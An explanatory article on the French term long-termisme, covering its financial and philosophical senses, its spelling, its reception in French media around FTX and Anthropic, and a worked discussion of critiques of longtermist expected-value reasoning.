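# Long-termisme: the French word for longtermism and its critical reception

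## What does long-termisme mean, and where does the word come from?

*Long-termisme*, or *longtermisme* in one word, is the French name for longtermism, the view that positively influencing the long-term future is a key moral priority. English-speaking philosophers, several of them at Oxford, developed the view, and its English name dates from 2017. French speakers in finance were already calling patient investors *long-termiste* and those who chased quick profit *court-termiste*. They still do, so French readers have to work out which meaning a writer intends.

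### The doctrine and its name

Longtermism developed within effective altruism (*altruisme efficace*), a movement that uses evidence and calculation to find where money and work do the most good. According to a French-language handbook, the *Manuel francophone altruisme efficace*, joining means staying open to every way of doing good, choosing between them based on evidence, and giving altruism a significant place in one's life. The handbook estimates that a working life lasts about 80,000 hours, and it keeps the name "Effective Altruism" in English in its French text. *L'Industrie du bien* (2019), an issue of the journal Les Cahiers antispécistes on philanthropy and the movement, uses French terms throughout its chapter titles, with *altruisme efficace* for the movement and *altruistes efficaces* for its members.

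Some effective altruists came to worry above all about existential risk (*risque existentiel*), the risk of an outcome that would wipe out the intelligent life that began on Earth or drastically and permanently reduce its prospects. A world dictatorship that nobody could ever overthrow would therefore qualify even if it killed no one.

The Scottish philosopher William MacAskill proposed the word "longtermism" in October 2017, after discussions that the philosophers Toby Ord and Joe Carlsmith had started. For years before that, people who cared about the far future had no name for their position beyond "people interested in x-risk reduction". In his post *‘Longtermism’* (2019), MacAskill explained that this phrase was clumsy and picked out the wrong people. Someone who thinks extinction is likely this century may want to prevent it purely for the sake of those now alive, while someone who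 cares a great deal about the year 5000 may work on political institutions or moral values and have no special interest in catastrophes.

He first defined longtermism as the view that the value of what we do now depends most on its effects in the very distant future. He soon decided that this was too strong a meaning for the unqualified word, partly for tactical reasons, because most people would probably agree that the far future is one important priority, but few would agree that it comes first. He pointed out that environmentalists believe protecting the environment matters, but do not have to believe that it always matters most. The movements he could think of that did claim to know the most important thing were totalitarian Marxism and fascism.

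So in 2019 MacAskill tried a milder definition with three parts: people who live later matter as much as people who live now, society currently favours the living, and we should correct that. Oddly, this meant longtermism would stop being true once society cared enough about the future, a consequence MacAskill accepted and thought was good. In November 2021 he settled on a simpler definition, that "positively influencing the longterm future is a key moral priority of our time". Strong longtermism is his name for the bolder view that improving the long-term future is *the* key moral priority. A critic who quotes the 2017 definition and a defender who quotes the 2021 one may therefore be arguing about different claims.

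Strong longtermism also needed a more careful definition, because the 2017 wording can be satisfied even when near-term effects decide which option is best. Suppose two charities would each do 1,000 units of good after the year 3000, but one would do 5 units this decade and the other 1. Nearly all the value of either gift lies in the far future, as the definition requires, yet the choice between them depends entirely on this decade. MacAskill and the philosopher Hilary Greaves therefore defined the view by comparing options. They proposed that in a wide class of decisions, the option that looks best beforehand is among the fairly small group whose expected effects on the very long run are best. To apply this, one ranks the options by their expected effects from some distant date onward (MacAskill suggests a thousand years from now), keeps the few at the top, and then uses nearer effects to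 choose among them. Greaves and MacAskill gave a second version about which option one *ought* to choose. A person could accept the first version and reject the second, for example by granting that a gift to the far future does the most good but still thinking that a promise to a friend comes first.

*Longtermism* (2025), by the research organisation Forethought, bases the argument for the weaker view on three ideas: future people matter, the future could be vast, and what we do now could predictably influence how well it goes. Longtermists often defend the first, a moral claim, by comparing time with space. If a person's suffering counts no less because it happens far away, it is hard to see why it should count less because it happens later. On the second, Carnegie Council's *Long-termism* (2022), a critical essay by Anja Kaspersen and Wendell Wallach, summarises MacAskill's comparison between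 the 8 billion people alive today and the hundreds of billions who could follow.

The third premise is the most open to empirical challenge, because it requires that people today can tell which actions will help people centuries from now. Longtermists usually answer by pointing to irreversible events. Extinction is the clearest case, since its effects are permanent and people now alive may be able to prevent it. MacAskill adds shaping values or political institutions before they become entrenched. Even so, Forethought's list of open research questions includes whether all such efforts might be intractable. The three premises alone make the long-term future only *a* priority, and making it *the* priority requires a further argument from expected value, which is the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability.

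### How French builds the word

The noun *long terme* is the opposite of *court terme*. Adding *-isme* gives *long-termisme*, a masculine noun formed like *court-termisme*, the habit of putting immediate results ahead of lasting ones. The form *long-termiste* is an adjective or a noun for a person, and is the same in the masculine and the feminine, as in *un fonds long-termiste* (a patient fund) and *une long-termiste* (a female longtermist, such as a philosopher).

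French has no general rule for joining two words once a suffix has turned them into one. *Tiers monde* (Third World) gives *tiers-mondisme* with a hyphen, while *Moyen Âge* (Middle Ages) gives *moyenâgeux* without. Both *long-termisme* and *longtermisme* are therefore open to a French writer, and they sound identical. The hyphen keeps the original phrase visible and lines the word up with *court-termisme*, where a solid spelling would put two t's side by side. (French business writing does have *courtermiste*, with a single t.)

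The solid form, "longtermisme", matches the English "longtermism". MacAskill argued for the English spelling because it is quicker to write and because familiar words lose their hyphens anyway, as when the Shorter Oxford English Dictionary removed hyphens from 16,000 entries in 2007. He also complained that "long-termism" looks like a long variety of "termism", a problem the hyphenated French word shares, though he admitted that "shorttermism" would look strange. ICP's *Longtermisme, altruisme efficace et transhumanisme* (2024), which announces a lecture at the Institut catholique de Paris by the computer scientist and philosopher Jean-Gabriel Ganascia, plainly uses the solid spelling for the doctrine. French newspapers print both spellings for the doctrine, so a hyphen does not reliably indicate the financial sense.

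### The older sense: patience

In February 2012 a French business magazine printed a column by François Derrien and Christophe Perignon, professors of finance at the business school HEC Paris. Their question, in Enjeux Les Echos' *Les investisseurs de long terme sont-ils des sauveurs ?* (2012), was whether long-term investors rescue companies in a crisis. When clients pull their money out of a mutual fund, the fund has to sell shares whether or not it expects them to fall, and the selling itself pushes prices down. Investors who can wait need not join in. The column cites research from the Stockholm School of Economics on share prices after the bank Lehman Brothers failed in 2008, which found milder falls at companies whose shareholders were "les plus long-termistes". (The line breaks right at the hyphen, so strictly the print leaves the spelling open, though *court-termistes* has a hyphen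 in the same column.)

The adjective here describes an investor's situation more than a belief, whereas "longtermist" in MacAskill's sense describes what someone believes, regardless of their finances. An investor can be more or less *long-termiste*, and this can change overnight. If frightened clients withdraw their savings, a fund becomes *court-termiste* whatever its managers think. Derrien and Perignon argue that the only real long-term investors are those sure of not needing cash soon, such as pension funds and sovereign wealth funds.

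French speakers also used the same vocabulary in politics. Laurens (2014), in *Financement de long terme*, a set of slides for HEC's finance club, blamed renewable terms of four or five years for the "court-termistes" habits of elected officials, and also applied the adjective to financial regulation. Andersson and Prat (2015), in *Gouverner le « long terme »*, traced *long terme* as a category of French government to exchanges of ideas between French and American thinkers around 1960. These exchanges led to *la prospective*, the French practice of studying possible futures to guide state decisions.

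In this older sense, the long term is usually shorter than a human life. The Office québécois de la langue française (OQLF), Quebec's public language authority, defines the financial sense of *long terme* as a transaction concluded for a long period, which for bonds starts at eight years. In management, the OQLF pairs the phrase with the economist's "long-run", the time within which all costs become variable, which has no fixed number of years. Laurens complained that finance usually counts five years as long, when a 45-year-old saving for retirement may need to plan for another 45. All of these periods are much shorter than the thousand years at which MacAskill's long run begins.

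Length of time does not fully separate the two senses. In *Le capital patient*, a paper for the think tank Terra Nova, Bouzidi, Chalumeau and colleagues (2016) attacked "capitalisme court-termiste" in terms that a longtermist might use. They argued that accounting rules and demands for high returns had shrunk the horizon of business to three months. On the New York Stock Exchange, the average share was held for five years in the 1980s and for five months in 2010. They favoured patient capital, which would finance infrastructure and innovation "sans sacrifier les générations futures" (without sacrificing future generations), and one of their remedies was to give double voting rights to shareholders who promised to keep their shares for two years. A mention of future generations is therefore not enough to identify the doctrine. Bouzidi and colleagues wanted investors to stop neglecting the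 future, but they did not make the claim that the philosophers added about how the interests of the unborn weigh against those of the living.

The English word has the same double meaning. Dictionary.com's entry for *long-termism* dates the word to 1985–90, about thirty years before MacAskill's proposal, and quotes Collins's definition, "the tendency to focus attention on long-term gains". One commenter under MacAskill's post noted that the hyphenated form was already used in finance and investment, and thought the two meanings were broadly compatible. Another thought the adjective was more of a problem, because people may call a government policy "longtermist" just for looking a few decades ahead.

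### One sentence, two readings

A French newspaper might write, *Il faut saluer le long-termisme de cette entreprise familiale* ("This family firm's *long-termisme* deserves praise"). In the older sense of the word, this is a fairly common claim. Institut Montaigne's *Vive le long terme !*, a think-tank report in defence of family businesses, credits them with a "vision de long terme" and with exceptional resilience during the financial crisis. One could check the newspaper's claim by looking at how much profit the firm reinvests, or whether it kept its research budget through a bad year.

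In the philosophical sense, the same words mean that the firm has adopted a moral doctrine. Its owners would think that people born in a thousand years count as much as their present employees, and they might give part of their profits to preventing engineered pandemics. The firm's accounts would be poor evidence of this belief, so one would have to ask the owners. A firm could easily plan for the long term without its owners holding the doctrine, and a founder who held it could give a fortune to help people in the far future while running the company from quarter to quarter.

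The gap narrows when the subject is a state, because planning for future citizens is part of a government's job. *Le long-termisme de l'État* would normally mean that the state maintains its railways and plans ahead for pensions. The Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court and the government's legal adviser, says in its study *Anchoring Public Action in the Long Term* (2025) that the long term is in principle the natural timescale of the modern state. A reader could accept this claim about the purpose of states without holding any view about the year 3000. But a French reader who knows the word only from articles about Silicon Valley might take *le long-termisme de l'État* to mean that the government had adopted longtermist philosophy.

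A translator can prevent most of this confusion with a few extra words. In English, the family firm has "patience" or "a long-term outlook", and "longtermism" would be a mistranslation. In French, the doctrine needs a label at first mention, for instance *le long-termisme, doctrine philosophique qui fait de l'avenir lointain une priorité morale* (a philosophical doctrine that makes the distant future a moral priority), and the word alone is enough after that. The noun next to the adjective often makes its meaning clear, as in *un fonds long-termiste* or *un philosophe long-termiste*. *Un milliardaire long-termiste* is more ambiguous, since a billionaire may be a patient investor, a follower of MacAskill or both.

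The confusion has already happened in English, over a United Nations document. In *Our Common Agenda*, Secretary-General António Guterres proposed a "Futures Laboratory" that would help governments "enhance long-termism, forward action and adaptability". In their essay for the Carnegie Council, Kaspersen and Wallach italicised the word and took it as a sign that MacAskill's philosophy ran through the whole agenda. The older reading seems at least as natural. "Forward action and adaptability" describe good administration, and Terra Nova could have made the complaint they quote from Guterres, that political and economic incentives favour immediate gains. They did have some grounds for suspicion, since MacAskill had answered questions about his involvement in writing the document. A French translator would have found it harder to leave the meaning open, because readers would have taken *une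 vision à long terme* to mean that Guterres wanted better planning, and *le longtermisme* to mean that he had adopted a philosophy.

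## How did the word enter French media and books, and what tone does it carry?

In English, the idea moved from philosophical discussion to headlines in 2022. The philosopher Katie Steele (2022), in *‘Longtermism’—why the million-year philosophy can't be ignored*, attributed this to two events. In August, MacAskill published *What We Owe the Future*, a book for general readers that Elon Musk endorsed. In November, the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed. Its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, was one of the movement's best-known funders.

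The bankruptcy still shapes how French writers introduce the subject. In November 2026 the online review Le Grand Continent published *Qu'est-ce que l'altruisme efficace ?*, an interview conducted by Xavier Olessa-Daragon and Elise Mekkaoui (2026). The interviewers began with Bankman-Fried, by then convicted of fraud, who they said had used the movement to hide his dealings behind "un voile de vertu" (a veil of virtue). They raised the scandal to get past it, and urged readers to look at where the movement's ideas came from. But they evidently expected French readers who had heard of effective altruism to have heard of it through FTX.

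It is harder to say when *long-termisme* first appeared in the French press with its philosophical meaning. The earliest securely dated French text that certainly uses the word in this sense is the Institut catholique de Paris's announcement of Ganascia's lecture in 2024, which is a university notice, not journalism. The title puts *longtermisme* next to *altruisme efficace* and *transhumanisme* without explanation, so the organisers probably thought that some of their audience already knew the word. French journalists may well have used it earlier, during the events of 2022 or the arguments over AI in 2023. Finding the first article would take a search of newspaper archives that excluded uses of the word in its financial sense, about patient shareholders.

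Effective altruism already had French readers before this, partly through the movement against speciesism (the practice of giving animals' interests less weight because of their species), as in the 2019 issue of *Les Cahiers antispécistes*. *L'Amorce*, another French antispeciesist magazine, has published a defence of effective altruism by the philosopher Richard Yetter Chappell. It answers *The Good It Promises, the Harm It Does*, a collection of critical essays whose contributors complain, among other things, that social justice activists struggle to compete with effective altruism for money. Chappell compares the book to a satire by the nineteenth-century French economist Frédéric Bastiat, in which candlemakers petition against unfair competition from the sun. He argues that any change will harm someone and that the contributors never seriously compare the harms they list with the benefits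 to others.

L'Amorce's editors called Chappell's essay "incisive", so French readers have had sympathetic coverage as well as scandal. But Chappell was defending effective altruism, and a reader could agree with the whole essay and still think the distant future is not our concern, so praise for the movement should not count as praise for long-termisme.

### A dispatch from Paris

On 28 August 2023 the French news agency AFP sent out an English-language article from Paris, Joseph Boyle's *The fight over a 'dangerous' ideology shaping AI debate* (2023), which newspapers from Malaysia to Turkey reprinted. Boyle called longtermism "Silicon Valley's favourite philosophy" and wrote that it had helped to turn the debate on AI into one about human extinction. Critics thought that this distracted people from data theft, biased algorithms and other harms that AI was already causing.

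The main critic Boyle quoted was Émile Torres, a former longtermist and the author of a history of ideas about human extinction. Torres told AFP that longtermism rested on the kind of principles that people had used to justify mass murder and genocide. Torres saw danger in combining a utopia of almost infinite value with a utilitarian morality in which ends can justify means. Torres granted that some people sincerely feared extinction, but thought that profit drove much of the talk about it and that an apocalypse made a better story than Kenyan workers earning $1.32 an hour. Boyle similarly wrote that Musk and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, had signed open letters warning of extinction and stood to gain if people believed that only their products could prevent it.

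Boyle also traced longtermism to the Swedish philosopher Nick Bostrom's work on existential risk and transhumanism, the idea that technology can augment human beings. This link had drawn an accusation of eugenics from the AI researcher Timnit Gebru, who wrote on X in 2022 that "Longtermism is eugenics under a different name" and pointed out that transhumanism had links to eugenics from the start. Julian Huxley, the biologist who coined the word "transhumanism", also presided over the British Eugenics Society. Bostrom had once listed "dysgenic pressures" as an existential risk, meaning, in Boyle's paraphrase, less intelligent people having children faster than their smarter peers. In January 2023 Bostrom apologised for racist posts from the 1990s and denied supporting eugenics "as the term is commonly understood".

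Boyle's choice of sources did a lot to set the tone. Torres is the only person in the article who spoke to AFP. The two people on the other side, Bostrom and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, appear through an apology and a deleted tweet, neither of which defends longtermism. MacAskill does not appear. A reader who first met the doctrine here would have learned what its critics feared, but little about why a sensible person might accept it.

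The article's definition was also loose. Boyle wrote that longtermists feel bound to produce the best outcomes for the greatest number of humans, and that trillions of future people therefore matter far more than those alive now. That is close to strong longtermism but goes well beyond MacAskill's 2021 wording. Boyle added that longtermists must oppose a machine capable of destroying humanity whatever the consequences, and cited Yudkowsky's tweet as an example. Asked how many people could die to stop such a machine, Yudkowsky replied that there only needed to be enough survivors "to form a viable reproductive population", since humanity would then still have a chance of reaching the stars.

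The answer is alarming, and the remark about the stars does sound longtermist, but it is one person's tweet. Boyle's article also conflated people who fear extinction soon with those who care about the very distant future, two groups MacAskill had coined the word to distinguish.

The spelling of the word changed in some outlets that copied the text. The Star's *The fight over a ‘dangerous’ ideology shaping AI debate* (2023), in Malaysia, kept "longtermism", as did Taipei Times (2023) a day later. Hürriyet Daily News' *The fight over a 'dangerous' ideology shaping AI debate*, a shortened version from Turkey, opened with "long termism" but wrote "longtermist" as one word two sentences later. The two-word spelling invites the misreading MacAskill had complained about. Genetic Literacy Project's *Longtermism and AI*, a partial reprint from October 2023, used both "Longtermism" and "Longertmism"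 in its headings.

The cuts mattered more than the misprints. Genetic Literacy Project removed Torres, Gebru and Bostrom, along with the whole passage on eugenics. It kept Yudkowsky's tweet, the most shocking quotation, and mentioned "increasingly vocal critics" without naming any.

None of these copies counts as a French use of the word, even though the article came from a French agency. A French translator would have had to choose a spelling and a noun to introduce the word. Boyle used "philosophy", "ideology" and "movement" interchangeably within a few paragraphs. In French, *philosophie* sounds respectable, *idéologie* is usually an accusation, and *mouvement* suggests members and money, so the translator could have made the article gentler or harsher without changing the facts.

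### Books about the apocalypse

The French-language books that followed were mostly about Silicon Valley and power. In *Les prophètes de l'IA*, the journalist Thibault Prévost (2024) asked why the technology industry was selling the end of the world. The same year, Loup Cellard and Guillaume Heuguet (2024) edited a collection on the ideologies of Silicon Valley for the publisher Audimat, with contributors including the historian Fred Turner and the sociologist Ruha Benjamin. In its description of the book, the publisher criticises the familiar story of hippies, hackers and libertarian students who converted to capitalism, and proposes to look instead at venture capital, openly reactionary investors, the influence of religion and colonialism, and apocalyptic visions of the future. It argues that moralising about technology bosses is no longer enough, because ideas from philosophy, finance,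 management and design also support their power.

Long-termisme would fit easily into that programme, but the description does not mention it. One of the contributors, the American political scientist Dave Karpf, has attacked longtermism by name in English. His *Against Jackpot-Longtermism* reuses an objection he first made to a clock under construction inside a mountain in Texas, which will tick once a year for 10,000 years. Its builders meant it as a monument to long-term thinking. Karpf saw "a profound failure of the imagination", because today's technology barons were ignoring a catastrophe already on its way. He thinks longtermism has the same fault. French readers can therefore buy Karpf's work in translation, but it may not include his criticism of longtermism, since he also writes about Silicon Valley more broadly.

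In 2025 much of the argument shifted to another word, *technofascisme*. That year the journalists Nastasia Hadjadji and Olivier Tesquet published *Apocalypse nerds*, subtitled as an account of how the "techno-fascistes" took power. In *Les racines idéologiques du technofascisme*, an article in the Quebec journal Possibles, Jonathan Durand Folco (2026) wrote that the word had soon become the public's term for the alliance between Silicon Valley's elites and Donald Trump's new administration. The description of *Nastasia Hadjadji et Olivier Tesquet technofascisme*, a podcast episode about the book, opens with the word in capitals and includes a warning that the phenomenon is starting to spread beyond the United States.

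*Long-termisme* is a moral view that a person can hold without allies, whereas *technofascisme* is a charge against a political alliance. The editors who introduced Hadjadji and Tesquet's interview *L'avenir du technofascisme* (2026) wrote that reactionaries and the apostles of new technology had united against common enemies, such as democratic institutions and international law, rather than around common principles. If that is right, no single moral doctrine could explain the alliance, and French critics of Silicon Valley had good reason to want a different word.

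The titles of Prévost's book and Hadjadji and Tesquet's book both contain the word *apocalypse*. Publishers choose titles to sell books, so this is weak evidence of what the books discuss. It does suggest that French publishers expected *apocalypse* to attract more readers than *long-termisme*.

### The money returns

Effective altruism came back into French discussion in 2026, this time as a subject for people who study government and technology. In June, *Effective Altruism* (Broi, 2026) appeared in Futuribles, a journal in the tradition of *la prospective*. Broi argued that the movement was still little known but had gained the ability to direct money, set priorities and influence research. The article covers how effective altruists choose their causes and how they came to work on governing AI, including the call for a pause in its development. It describes them as an extremely varied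 group, which is a reason not to treat *altruiste efficace* and *long-termiste* as synonyms.

Futuribles' English summary of the article refers to averting planetary catastrophes that poorly regulated AI might cause, but never uses the word "longtermism". Many people who have never thought about the far future share this concern, and a French civil servant could take it up without adopting any doctrine.

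In October the French finance site Boursorama reported that Anthropic, the American AI company that makes the chatbot Claude, would soon sell shares to the public, and that its co-founders had promised to give away 80% of their fortunes. Boursorama's *Le secteur caritatif attend une manne de l'entrée en Bourse d'Anthropic* (2026) uses *manne*, French for manna from heaven, for the windfall charities were expecting. Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November.

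Le Grand Continent published its interview with Broi eight days later. Olessa-Daragon and Mekkaoui quoted an estimate by the technology site TechCrunch that Anthropic could direct up to $156 billion to philanthropy, and they saw the influence of effective altruism behind the figure. They mentioned a fund for public benefit that is due to receive 5% of Anthropic's shares, and the close ties between the movement and Daniela Amodei, the company's president. They also cited an October special issue of The Economist that called effective altruism the most important idea of the century and gave MacAskill space to reply.

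French interest in effective altruism had thus shifted from Bankman-Fried's fortune, which had made the movement look like a cover for fraud, to Anthropic's, which made it look like a power that readers needed to understand. Some American writers were less patient. Alex Shultz (2026), in *With Anthropic's IPO, Effective Altruism Is Ascendant. Which Is Bad*, complained that the listing had created millionaires and billionaires with ties to the movement. Beatrice Nolan (2026), in *Inside Anthropic's culture clash*, reported that the company was losing allies in the safety movement that had helped to create it. Olessa-Daragon and Mekkaoui titled their article "What is effective altruism?", but in the text they ask more pointedly how a method for evaluating policies against poverty ended up serving the giants of AI.

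### Three uses of the word

Their introduction contains *long-termisme* twice. Together with the lecture announcement of 2024, that makes three dated French uses in the philosophical sense.

| Date | Where | Spelling | Quotation marks | Noun that introduces it | Tone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | Institut catholique de Paris, lecture title | *longtermisme* | no | none | neutral |
| 27 November 2026 | Olessa-Daragon and Mekkaoui, first use | *long-termisme* | no | *courant* (current) | neutral |
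| 27 November 2026 | Olessa-Daragon and Mekkaoui, second use | *long-termisme* | yes | none | neutral |

Two of the three examples in the table have the hyphen, one has quotation marks, and none is hostile or favourable. The sample is tiny, and the second and third examples come from the same introduction. Both texts came from searches for the doctrine and for effective altruism, which are more likely to find writers who explain the subject than those who use the word in passing. Neither text comes from a daily newspaper, from Quebec or from Switzerland. The table therefore cannot show which spelling Le Monde prefers, whether Le Devoir's columnists dislike the doctrine, or how common the word is anywhere. The neutral tone may only reflect the kind of text, since people who announce a lecture or introduce an interview usually leave it to their guest to judge the doctrine.

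The interviewers describe long-termisme as a *courant* (current) that grew out of effective altruism. *Courant* is a mild noun that a French writer would also use for a school of painting. The description matches the history that MacAskill gives, and it lets a reader see long-termisme as part of effective altruism without taking them for the same thing.

Writers who distrust a new word, or think readers will not know it, normally put it in quotation marks the first time. Olessa-Daragon and Mekkaoui added the marks only at the second mention, where they say that the name of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust "évoque le « long-termisme »" (brings long-termisme to mind). They were discussing a name there, so the marks probably show that they meant the word itself, not that they disapproved of it.

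Their hyphen makes *long-termisme* look like "Long-Term" on the page, but the resemblance is weaker evidence than it seems because the word also has an older, financial sense. A patient shareholder might also found a trust for long-term benefit, and a French investor could easily read the name that way. Anthropic's own language makes the link to longtermism somewhat more likely. Victor Tangermann (2026), in *Anthropic Branded Itself as the Ethical AI Company*, quotes its stated aim of making "decisions that maximize positive outcomes for humanity in the long run", whereas a fund manager would normally have clients in mind. "The long run" could still mean thirty years, though, and the interviewers were careful to write *évoque*, claiming only a likeness and not an origin for the name.

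The name is also a poor guide to what the trust can do. According to Tangermann, it can overrule the company on safety and delay or stop the release of an AI model. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with AI risks, objected that the trustees have no authority over day-to-day decisions. Chaudhry did not expect the trust to be a key mechanism once the shares were trading.

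## Does long-termisme sacrifice the living to people who may never exist?

*Jusqu’au bout de l’humain*, an essay by Brad Tabas of the engineering school ENSTA Bretagne, is much more hostile to the doctrine. The anthropology journal Terrain published it in November 2023, in Lise Garond's French translation from the English. According to a footnote, the thinkers Tabas attacks generally call themselves *long-termistes*, transhumanists, neo-rationalists or theorists of existential risk. The word *long-termiste* was therefore in print in French before the Institut catholique de Paris announced its 2024 lecture on long-termisme.

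Tabas calls all these people "néo-futuristes", a name they do not use, and objects to their moral argument for settling space, which rests on the number of future lives. MacAskill points out that civilisation on Earth might last hundreds of millions of years, while the stars will shine for trillions. The journalist Tom Chivers puts the number of future humans at up to 10⁵⁸ (a 1 followed by 58 zeros). He concludes that everything the world's charities now achieve is tiny compared with the benefit of slightly lowering the chance that humanity dies out before it reaches the stars.

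Tabas complains that this reasoning counts lives without asking what they would be like. Jeff Bezos looks forward to a trillion humans in the solar system and therefore a thousand Mozarts, a logic Tabas sums up as "plus = plus". But after studying an astronaut who had spent a year in orbit, the scientist Christopher Mason concluded that people would need protection built into their bodies just to survive a trip to Mars. The inventor Ray Kurzweil imagines our descendants as uploaded minds in a swarm of microscopic robots. If that is the price of 10⁵⁸ lives, Tabas argues, they are worth much less than the sum assumes. (Tabas admits that better technology might let us keep our bodies.)

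Tabas goes too far in saying that the sum would still favour expansion if every future person led the worst existence imaginable. Tabas attributes this to the philosopher Derek Parfit, but Parfit's "repugnant conclusion" is about lives barely worth living. If we simply add up well-being, enough of those lives can outweigh a smaller population of very happy people. Lives worse than nothing count as negative, so adding more lowers the total. Tabas is more convincing in saying that the same arithmetic could require us and our children to live terribly so that enough people can exist later. Tabas quotes MacAskill's reply that the repugnant conclusion is less repugnant than it first appears.

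Tabas also argues that the doctrine helps to excuse the wealth of Bezos and Musk by treating billionaires' risky investments as the best way into space. In *The toxic ideology of longtermism* (2023), the philosopher Alice Crary discusses a similar complaint, that longtermists indulge rich donors' fantasies and ignore where the money came from. Crary finds it correct as far as it goes but "desperately incomplete". The complaint does not answer the argument from numbers, because a vain donor could still give to the right cause.

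### What a million dollars buys

Suppose that saving a life costs $5,000, so that $1 million saves 200 people. This is a round but realistic figure. The philosopher Peter Singer (2026) writes in *The critics of the effective altruism movement don’t understand it* that effective altruists have directed $1.4 billion to charities expected to save over 340,000 lives, or about $4,100 per life.

Now suppose, purely for illustration, that spending the same million on preventing human extinction would lower the risk by one in a billion, and that a trillion people will live in the future if humanity survives. A trillion multiplied by one in a billion is 1,000, so this second gift saves 1,000 lives in expectation. A donor who goes by expected lives saved will choose it, and 200 people whom the money could have saved will die, which is the sacrifice the critics have in mind.

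The second gift saves more lives only in expectation. It has a one-in-a-billion chance of saving a trillion people and will almost certainly change nothing, whereas the first donor can be fairly confident of saving about 200. The tiny probability seems less strange on a larger scale. If each additional million dollars lowered the risk of extinction by the same amount, a trillion dollars would lower it by one in a thousand, and a government might well think that worth discussing.

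### The probabilities are guesses

Nobody has measured how much a million dollars reduces the risk of extinction. If the reduction is one in ten billion, the second gift saves only 100 people in expectation and the ranking reverses. The two gifts tie at one in five billion, and it is hard to see what evidence a donor could use to judge whether a project falls above or below that figure.

A longtermist can reply that the other donor is guessing too. Anyone who counts all lives equally and gives to the health charity because it saves more of them is assuming that the reduction is smaller than one in five billion. This is a fair point, so uncertainty alone does not favour the living. If the project has a one-in-four chance of working as advertised and otherwise does nothing, it still saves 250 lives in expectation.

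The reply is weaker if the project might do harm. Someone could use research meant to prevent engineered pandemics to start one. Suppose there is a 60% chance that the gift lowers the risk by one in a billion and a 40% chance that it raises it by the same amount. The expected gain falls to 200 lives, the same as for the health charity. A donor therefore has to be reasonably sure of the direction of the effect as well as its size.

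In their Democracy Journal critique of MacAskill's book, Reich and Manuali also focus on prediction. They call the first two steps of the argument, that future people matter and that there could be very many of them, "simple and unassailable", since nobody gives future generations zero value. They question whether people today can reliably make those lives better. Strong longtermism requires a great deal of this ability because it ranks the far future above everything else, while the weaker view requires only that we can sometimes tell that an action will help.

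### Very large numbers

If we replace the trillion future people with Chivers's 10⁵⁸, the extinction project beats the health charity as long as it lowers the risk by more than 2 in 10⁵⁶. No conceivable evidence could show that a project lowers the risk by less than that. Doubt about the probability was enough to reverse the ranking before, but now it makes no practical difference, and as long as the project helps at all, it always ranks above helping people alive today.

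Émile Torres made a similar calculation in *The Dangerous Ideas of “Longtermism” and “Existential Risk”* (2021), an essay for the magazine Current Affairs. Torres compared a billion poor people alive today with 10 billion future people. In this example, a longtermist who could help only one group should choose the future people because there are more of them, even though they make up just one ten-trillionth of the 10²³ people who might live one day.

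Tabas thinks that moral theory reaches a kind of singularity at this scale, where normally reliable rules of thumb stop working. Tabas compares this to Aristotle's remark that piling up money is somewhat unnatural, because a person can own unlimited gold but can consume only a limited amount. The comparison gives a reason to distrust a method when it is applied to 10⁵⁸ people, even if it has been reliable for choosing between hospitals, though it does not prove that the sum is wrong.

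One response is to ignore extremely small probabilities, but that requires choosing a cut-off. A cut-off of one in a million might imply that a driver needn't wear a seat belt on a short trip.

In response, MacAskill has usually declined to follow the argument to its limit. In The Atlantic's *Effective altruism’s philosopher king just wants to be practical* (2022), he complained that people think a view is unjustified unless its holder acts on "the most extreme version". This is a good defence of someone who gives some money to prevent pandemics and some to the poor. It works less well for strong longtermism, since philosophers normally test a principle by what it implies in extreme cases.

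The economist Tyler Cowen raised such a case in the Conversations with Tyler episode *William MacAskill on Effective Altruism, Moral Progress, and Cultural Innovation*. He asked whether humans should spend much of their time and resources destroying nature if wild animals suffer more than they enjoy life. MacAskill granted that this was "a possible implication" but thought it very unlikely to be the best thing to do, because "there's far more future" than there is nature. He avoided a shocking conclusion by appealing to the size of the future, the same appeal that worries the critics.

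Longtermists have a better answer to the charge of harming people than to the charge of failing to help them. Tabas suggests in a footnote that the philosophy could justify stealing money if the thief reinvested it for the greatest good. This is true if the only rule is to maximise expected lives, since taking the $1 million from the health charity and spending it on preventing extinction would bring a net gain of 800 expected lives. But a longtermist who accepts Greaves and MacAskill's claim about which option is best can reject their claim about what one ought to do, and hold that theft is wrong even for a good cause. A rule against theft still does nothing for the 200 people if the donor chooses to give to the other project.

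### People who may never exist

The sum above left out the people alive today, who would also die if humanity went extinct. There are about 8 billion of them, so reducing the risk of extinction by one in a billion saves 8 of them in expectation. If only the living count, the health charity does better, saving 200 lives compared with 8. The extinction project would have to be 25 times as effective to match it.

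Possible people might have no claim on us because, if humanity died out, they would never exist, so there would be nobody to complain of having missed out. Tabas does not go this far, but says that any legitimate argument for leaving Earth should be about the quality of life of a finite number of beings who live limited, ecologically vulnerable lives, as we do.

The objection is much weaker when there will be future people whatever we do. There will presumably be children in 2150, and they will suffer if we flood their cities. But a different energy policy would change who meets whom and when they have children, so different children would be born. The children in the flooded city therefore could not say that a better policy would have made them better off. Most people still think it wrong to flood the city, which suggests that we can have duties to future people without knowing who they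 will be.

None of this shows that we should try to bring more people into existence. Someone who wants future lives to go well but doesn't care how many there are could accept the weaker form of longtermism and still reject the example's appeal to 1,000 expected lives. MacAskill (2025) argues in *Better Futures* that improving the quality of the future matters as much as survival. His argument is relevant to such a person, and it partly answers Tabas's complaint that the sums ignore quality.

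Indifference to numbers also has a problem. Most people think it is bad to create a child whose life will contain only misery. If miserable lives make the future worse and happy ones add nothing, a painless end to humanity starts to look like an improvement, since some future lives will certainly be miserable. Few critics of longtermism would want to accept that, so they probably have to give some value to happy future lives. In the example, a donor who gives each happy future life a little under a fifth of the weight of a present life would value the two gifts equally.

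### Does the doctrine neglect climate change?

English-language critics add that longtermists care too little about the climate. An article on the environmental website Resilience (2022) says that they worry less about it than about artificial superintelligence, because their priority is preventing extinction or permanent collapse and they think AI is the likelier cause. It also says that they find the loss of 99% of the population "acceptable" if the survivors can rebuild industry. Torres begins the Current Affairs essay with a 2020 remark by Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, that climate change would not be an existential risk "unless there's a runaway scenario", in which warming feeds on itself uncontrollably.

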